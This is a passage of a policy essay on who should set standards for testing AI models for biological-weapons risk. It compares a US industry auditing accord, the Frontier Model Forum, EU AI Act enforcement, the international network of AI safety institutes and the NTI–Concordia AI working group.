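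Mascellino summarises its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports.

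Published accounts of the accord mention no test, threshold or other measure of biological risk. To meet the biosecurity commitment, one company could use a benchmark, another an uplift trial and another a panel of experts. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a common measure might come later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the accord that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

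The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning its steps into law "over time". It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December after a meeting with the president's Super Intelligence Force, though none for when the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

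Under this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check. The company will also write those standards itself. Financial auditors compare a business's books with accounting rules that the business did not write. Auditors of biological safeguards have no such rules, so they might confirm that a company ran all its tests and followed its policy without learning whether the tests measure anything dangerous. Liu's complaint about the NSA applies here in a milder form, because each company will both write its standards and choose its auditor.

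An auditor with enough access could still read the test questions that the public cannot see, check the scoring, and find out whether managers ignored a bad result. How much outsiders gain will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish, which the reported commitments do not cover.

### Consensus or official decision

Scientists reach a consensus when people who were free to disagree have examined the evidence and mostly come to the same view. By that standard, a measure that nobody outside the government can inspect is an official decision rather than a scientific consensus. Outsiders who accept it are trusting the institution that made it, because they can't evaluate the measure itself.

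Official decisions can be good. The NSA knows things about hacking that few outsiders do, and a developer may find a clear answer from the government more useful than years of academic argument. If a dangerous model were due for release next month, few people would want officials to wait for a consensus. But an official decision is only as reliable as the people who made it, and hardly anyone else is in a position to correct their mistakes.

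Consensus is still possible when tests are secret, because scientists with security clearances can examine classified work and disagree with one another about it. Publishing a method lets other people check it but does not ensure that they will, so a secret test that several independent teams have tried to find flaws in might deserve more confidence than a public test that nobody has checked.

For biology, it would be hard to find enough people for such a closed group. It would need biologists who understand the threat, AI specialists who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and experts in measurement, all with clearances and some with no stake in the results. Many of the people who have found faults in biological evaluations so far work at universities, non-profits and small research groups. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has proposed a forum with clearances for some company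 staff, which would include developers but not most of these critics.

A government could also name the organisations that took part in a closed review, say whether they could record objections, and report how far they agreed, all without disclosing any test questions. Outsiders would then have some basis for judging whether the experts had reached a consensus or an agency had decided on its own. The White House would not even disclose who had seen the framework for hacking tests.

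The distinction will matter more if Congress gives the tests legal force. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and could block dangerous models. A company whose model was blocked would want to know which test it had failed and why, and a court might too. If the regulator had published its method, it could at least defend its reasoning in public, even if a judge had to read the questions in private.

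Secrecy could also limit checks by other governments. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute might be unable to join its American counterpart in testing a model before release, as it did in 2024. If two governments test a model separately and get similar results, that provides some reassurance even when neither publishes its questions, because they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

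## Industry, European and international routes to agreement

Several bodies besides national institutes are trying to settle how to test for biological risk. The leading developers have their own forum, the European Union has a law, nine countries and the EU have linked their institutes in a network, and non-profits bring together experts whose governments rarely cooperate. Whether a national government has to lead depends on who takes part in each effort, what it can require, what it has produced, and whose interests it represents.

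### The companies' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), applicants must show that they can develop or deploy leading models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The six members listed in the report do not include xAI, France's Mistral AI or any Chinese developer.

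Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum says it does not lobby. Four of the six board members named in its annual report worked in policy, public affairs or global affairs at their companies.

The Forum's positions on biology come from a bi-monthly working group of company specialists and outside biosafety experts. The Forum also held discussions with people from universities, industry and government before it declared an emerging consensus on thresholds in 2025. Its brief does not name the outside participants or record whether any of them disagreed.

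An industry forum is a good way to find out what companies already agree on, but it can't make a reluctant member go further, and members can later change their minds. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum recorded that Anthropic compared the help a model gave people with basic technical backgrounds to the help available from online resources in 2023. Anthropic's current policy doesn't state a comparison for that level. Google's threshold at the time was based on whether a model's help would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and it now refers to expected harm in set scenarios.

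The Forum's members employ the people who oversee its work, which raises the worry that companies are setting a test for themselves.

AI companies also help fund the outsiders who design the tests. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by Nemesys Insights. The Forum also helped fund the Active Site laboratory trial. The Virology Capabilities Test and the Active Site trial, two of the most important pieces of public evidence on biological misuse, were therefore partly funded by the companies whose models were tested.

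Neither study shows obvious bias in favour of its funders. The virology test produced some of the most alarming results about their models, and Active Site registered its main outcome in advance. Developers can also reasonably pay for tests of their own products. But a funder can influence which questions researchers ask, even without influencing the results, and few other organisations are paying for this work on a similar scale.

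The Forum has one advantage that no institute can copy. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", including those relevant to biological weapons. If one company found something alarming in its tests, it could warn its competitors directly. An institute with voluntary agreements learns only what each developer chooses to tell it.

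The industry and government routes also overlap. According to its *Publications* page, the Frontier Model Forum joined the US institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024 and answered the institute's request for information on biological models that December.

### European law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Such risks include lowering the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*.

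These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model, or order a recall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The British and American institutes have none of these powers.

The Act includes little about how to test a model, so the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. A company can meet its duties under the Act by following the Code's safety and security chapter, or show that it complies in some other way. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code could harm innovation in Europe, but it must still comply with the Act.

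An appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) points out. These requirements are sensible, and unusual in carrying legal weight. However, two companies could both meet them with trials that used different participants, baselines and tasks, so nobody could compare the results.

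GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that the rules leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk, document it and report it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ enough to make the results hard to compare. GovAI also found that companies mostly test the standard public version of a model, and that the Office can see little of how they respond to worrying findings before or after release.

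The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. Companies should:

- evaluate the biological risks of "trusted access" programmes, which typically give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risks after release
- report how well their safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at misuse
- state which response follows when a model reaches each capability threshold
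- report biological uplift in a standard format.

A standard format for reporting uplift would most directly address the problem of comparison. Companies might still use different baselines, but regulators could see that one had measured against the tools of 2021 and another against the latest chatbots. Stating responses in advance would make it harder for a company to decide what a threshold meant after seeing the result. But none of the five priorities calls for a common threshold, so companies could report in the same format and still act at different levels of danger. Some of the recommendations also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

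The Office is also commissioning its own biological evaluations. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop them as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The other members include Nemesys Insights and GovAI, so GovAI is advising on rules enforced by an office that has hired it. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US centre.

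If the US government, the EU and AI companies all buy tests from the same few specialists, their methods will probably converge, which may bring about more agreement than any formal negotiation. But their tests would also share the specialists' blind spots, and matching results from two governments would be much less reassuring if one organisation had written both tests.

European law has a gap for specialised biological models. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* notes that the AI Office's guidelines define general-purpose models partly by a computing-power cut-off of 10²³ operations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had suggested the same cut-off to the US institute but advised against relying on it alone.

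It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will enforce the Act. In October, Euronews reported on incidents at AI companies in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Critics in Europe had already complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Enforcement would be harder still in a dispute over a biological uplift study, because the Office would have to show that a company had chosen the wrong baseline when experts do not agree on the right one.

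### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

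The network has published three joint testing exercises, none of which covered biology. Their main aim was to find out whether institutes could run the same test in the same way, which turned out to be surprisingly difficult.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. On primary-school maths problems, Singapore's initial score was 89.9%, more than five points below the American one. The teams shared their code and traced the differences to limits on the length of answers and the way the software read them. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

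The British, Singaporean and US AI safety institutes deliberately gave a model different instructions on a reading test. It scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). If 80 had been the threshold for stronger safeguards, the model would have crossed it only in the US. A common biological threshold would have the same problem unless the parties also agreed on how to run the test.

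The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards worked equally well in ten languages. It covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. A separate part dealt with cybersecurity.

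The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. For leaks and fraud, AI models graded the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human graders about 23% to 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. This is a reason for caution about using AI models to grade long answers about biology. The United States was not among the participants listed.

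Governments have instead tested biological abilities in smaller groups, as Britain and America did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. One reason may be that two close allies can exchange hazardous questions more easily than ten members can.

The network's first guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, also omits the hardest parts of biological testing. It covers only tests that a computer can grade and leaves out human uplift studies, expert assessments, tests of safeguards, and the interpretation of results.

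Even the general advice needs some adapting for biology. The guide recommends that testers use most of a benchmark's questions to find the best way to prompt a model, and keep the other 20% to 30% for the reported score. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has only 60 questions, so that would leave 12 to 18 for the score. At a true score of about 63%, the margin of error would be roughly 22 to 27 percentage points, compared with about 12 if testers used all 60. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, though, and says the number of questions usually matters more.

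The members had agreed on some broader principles by February 2026, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and separate reporting for each evaluation. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they were still discussing whether evaluations should start from an account of how harm could occur, what information testers should share, and how flexible a reporting template should be. All three questions matter for biology. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive datasets on chemical and biological hazards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

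Members also bring their own national interests. In a February statement about the network, NIST (2026) said the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reported in October that the US government opposes international regulation (Uuk, 2026).

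These disagreements make it unlikely that the network will set common limits soon, but it could still influence the law. The AI Office represents the EU in the network and has to decide whether a company's evaluation is valid and reproducible. If the network produced good guidance on uplift studies, the Office could use it to judge what companies submit.

### Independent groups

Non-profits can bring together people whom governments would struggle to. In autumn 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, gathered more than 50 experts in two online working groups. According to Teran, writing for NTI, the evaluations group wanted standard ways to assess models and more third-party testing.

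NTI then worked with RAND on a workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside that year's AI Action Summit. Officials, technical experts and people from industry, all from advanced industrial economies, discussed the role of AI safety institutes in managing biological risk. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) summarises what the participants recommended.

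The participants preferred specific, measurable indicators to broad scenarios. They suggested "if–then" thresholds, under which a given result leads to a given response even when nobody can calculate the full risk. They also asked for jointly developed tests that use safe stand-ins for dangerous work, rules that change with the technology, and better information sharing between AI developers and biosecurity specialists. Their other recommendations were to develop technical protections, such as access controls, and to continue the collaboration.

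GovAI called for named responses 20 months after the workshop, and the idea is much the same as the workshop's "if–then" thresholds. People who work on this problem often reach similar conclusions, but a workshop cannot require anyone to act on them.

In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice, with technical input from SecureBio. It will include experts from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that develop or run biological evaluations. NTI gives it four tasks:

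1. Clarify what biological evaluations measure, and how their design relates to the threat models behind them.
2. Identify when testers can compare results across different AI systems and settings.
3. Separate what a result shows about the abilities tested from what it suggests about biological risk.
4. Examine how standards of evidence and thresholds for action affect the way people use results.

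The group will first compare published methods, then develop shared terms and a minimum reporting baseline, meaning the least that any tester should disclose about a result. Without this baseline, people may mistake a difference in how two teams ran a test for a difference between two models. Singapore's maths score shows how easily that could happen.

A short reporting list that testers in all four places used would be more valuable than a thorough one that many ignored. The need for another standard is not obvious, since *STREAM* already covers benchmarks in detail and there is plenty of other advice. NTI's announcement leaves the group to decide the contents, and the results will be voluntary.

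Chinese participation is the group's main advantage. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in the institute's hacking tests, two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The finding does not show how they would perform in biology, but anyone can download these models, and an agreement that left out their developers would miss some of the most capable models that people can run without a company's supervision.

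### Whether a national government has to lead

Each of these routes can do something that the British and American institutes cannot do alone:

| Route | What it adds | Where it still needs a national institute |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Competitors can warn one another about worrying findings | Checks by a body without a commercial stake |
| EU law | Officials can demand information and access, or order a recall | Secret knowledge of biological threats, much of which national governments hold |
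| Network of institutes | Several governments can find out whether they get the same result | Staff, access to models, and sensitive questions |
| NTI and Concordia AI group | Chinese and Western testers can work on a common method without a treaty | Any part of the work that involves classified material |

The parties could, for example, agree on a baseline for the next large trial with novices without a national government in charge. The NTI and Concordia AI group could recommend one and explain what testers should report about it. The Forum could encourage its members to use it, and institutes in two countries could run the same small pilot to see whether they got similar results. The AI Office could then ask every company covered by the Act to report against that baseline.

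A national institute would be much harder to replace when the parties decide whether the trial's task resembles a real threat, because that judgement may depend on secret intelligence. An institute can examine the task with people who know the evidence, then say publicly whether it is a reasonable stand-in. It can also test a model before release and tell outside scientists if the companies' results look wrong.

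A government doesn't need to lead the work on terms or reporting. An independent group may be better placed to lead it because it can include China and has no product to protect. Governments do need to be closely involved in checking tests against secret evidence and in compelling developers to take part. In Europe, a regulator is already responsible for compelling developers. The United States has a national centre for checking tests against secret evidence, but it no longer publishes reports on particular models, which makes it much harder for the other groups to use what it learns.
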